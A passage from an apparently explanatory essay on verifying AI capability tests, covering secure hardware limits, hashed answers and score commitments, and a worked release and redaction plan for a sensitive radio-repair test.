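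The hardware is also less secure than the description suggests. In 2025 academic researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that uses less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secret keys from the protected areas of current Intel and AMD processors. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, which the developer has if it hosts the test. The two sides should therefore put the machine in a building that neither controls, although they would then have to place some trust in whoever runs the building, which the hardware was supposed to make unnecessary.

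The bigger problem for replication is that nobody can read the transcripts when both sides keep their material secret. In a sealed test, environment faults like those in the Network's third exercise would show up only as a low score. The program can release more than the score without revealing the questions, for example how often the model refused, ran out of tokens or hit an error. It could also send a random tenth of the transcripts to a government institute.

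Secure hardware also can't show that the model the developer supplied for testing is the one the developer will sell. The developer could publish a fingerprint of the model file after the test, but customers would need a way to check that the service they use runs the same file.

*Hashed answers* suit the simplest tests. A hash function turns any text into a short code that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. In 2023 Paul Bricman proposed publishing a test's questions with hashes of the correct answers. Anyone can then hash a model's answer and check whether it matches, but they can't look up the correct one.

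Hashing protects only answers that are hard to guess. If the fault in a radio must be in one of 200 parts, an attacker can hash all 200 names in less than a second. A deliberately slow hash function that takes a second per guess raises this to just over three minutes. The answers also have to match exactly, because "R17" and "resistor 17" produce different hashes. The questions remain public, so hashing doesn't help if they are dangerous themselves.

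Hashes are more useful for proving that nobody has changed a result. If two laboratories each publish a hash of their score before comparing scores, neither can adjust its own after seeing the other's. The radio test has only 51 possible scores, so each laboratory has to add a long random string to its score before hashing it, and reveal the string afterwards. Otherwise, the other laboratory could work out the score by hashing all 51 possibilities.

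### A release plan for one sensitive test

Suppose a developer plans to release a new model on working day 45, and an outside laboratory will repeat the developer's radio test on it. The two have signed the following plan, and a government institute has agreed to hold the sensitive material.

| Working day | Who receives something | What they receive | What they don't receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The public | The purpose, the threshold, the definition of agreement, and a hash of the file of radios | The radios |
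| 1 | Three named people at the outside laboratory | The 50 radios, the test software, and remote use of the model without safeguards | The developer's score and transcripts |
| 21 | The developer and the outside laboratory | Each other's score, after both have published hashes, and then each other's transcripts in a data room | Copies to take away |
| 25 | The government institute | Everything, including successful prompts and both draft reports | Nothing withheld |
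| 26 | The developer | Five days to request redactions in the outside laboratory's report | A veto |
| 40 | The public | Both scores with their margins of error, an outline of the method, two invented sample radios, the conclusions, and a list of redactions with reasons | The real radios, the transcripts and the most effective prompts |
| When the test is retired | Vetted researchers | The radios | Prompts that still work on current models |

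The named people get any necessary export licences before day 0, because a government might otherwise stop the exchange halfway, as happened with access to some models in 2026. The real radios stay out of public view even after the test is retired, because they are still as dangerous as before, even though models training on them is no longer a concern.

Anyone who wants a passage removed has to identify it and give one of the reasons in the first table. If the reason is danger or a trade secret, a panel of three decides by majority. The panel consists of a member of the government institute, a radio expert with no ties to either laboratory, and a lawyer whom both sides chose before the test. Because a published file can't be recalled, a passage stays out if the panel hasn't decided on a possible danger by day 40, and the panel looks at it again after six months. An undecided trade secret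 also stays out, but the outside laboratory may state publicly that it disagrees. Only the government can overrule a legal restriction. Unless the law forbids it, both laboratories may always publish their scores, their conclusions, the fact that they made redactions, and whether the conclusions depend on the redacted passages.

No such panel exists, and a developer would have to accept one voluntarily, most likely before it knows its score. Suppose this developer did. The model repairs 21 radios in the developer's own test and 33 in the outside laboratory's, which uses better prompts. The developer asks the panel to remove both the prompts and the score of 33, arguing that the prompts would help an attacker and the score would attract one. The panel removes the prompts but keeps the score, because anyone could discover the model's ability after its release. On day 40 the public reads that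 the model repaired 33 radios, three more than the threshold. The public also learns that the prompts are secret and that the government institute used them to repeat a sample of the repairs.
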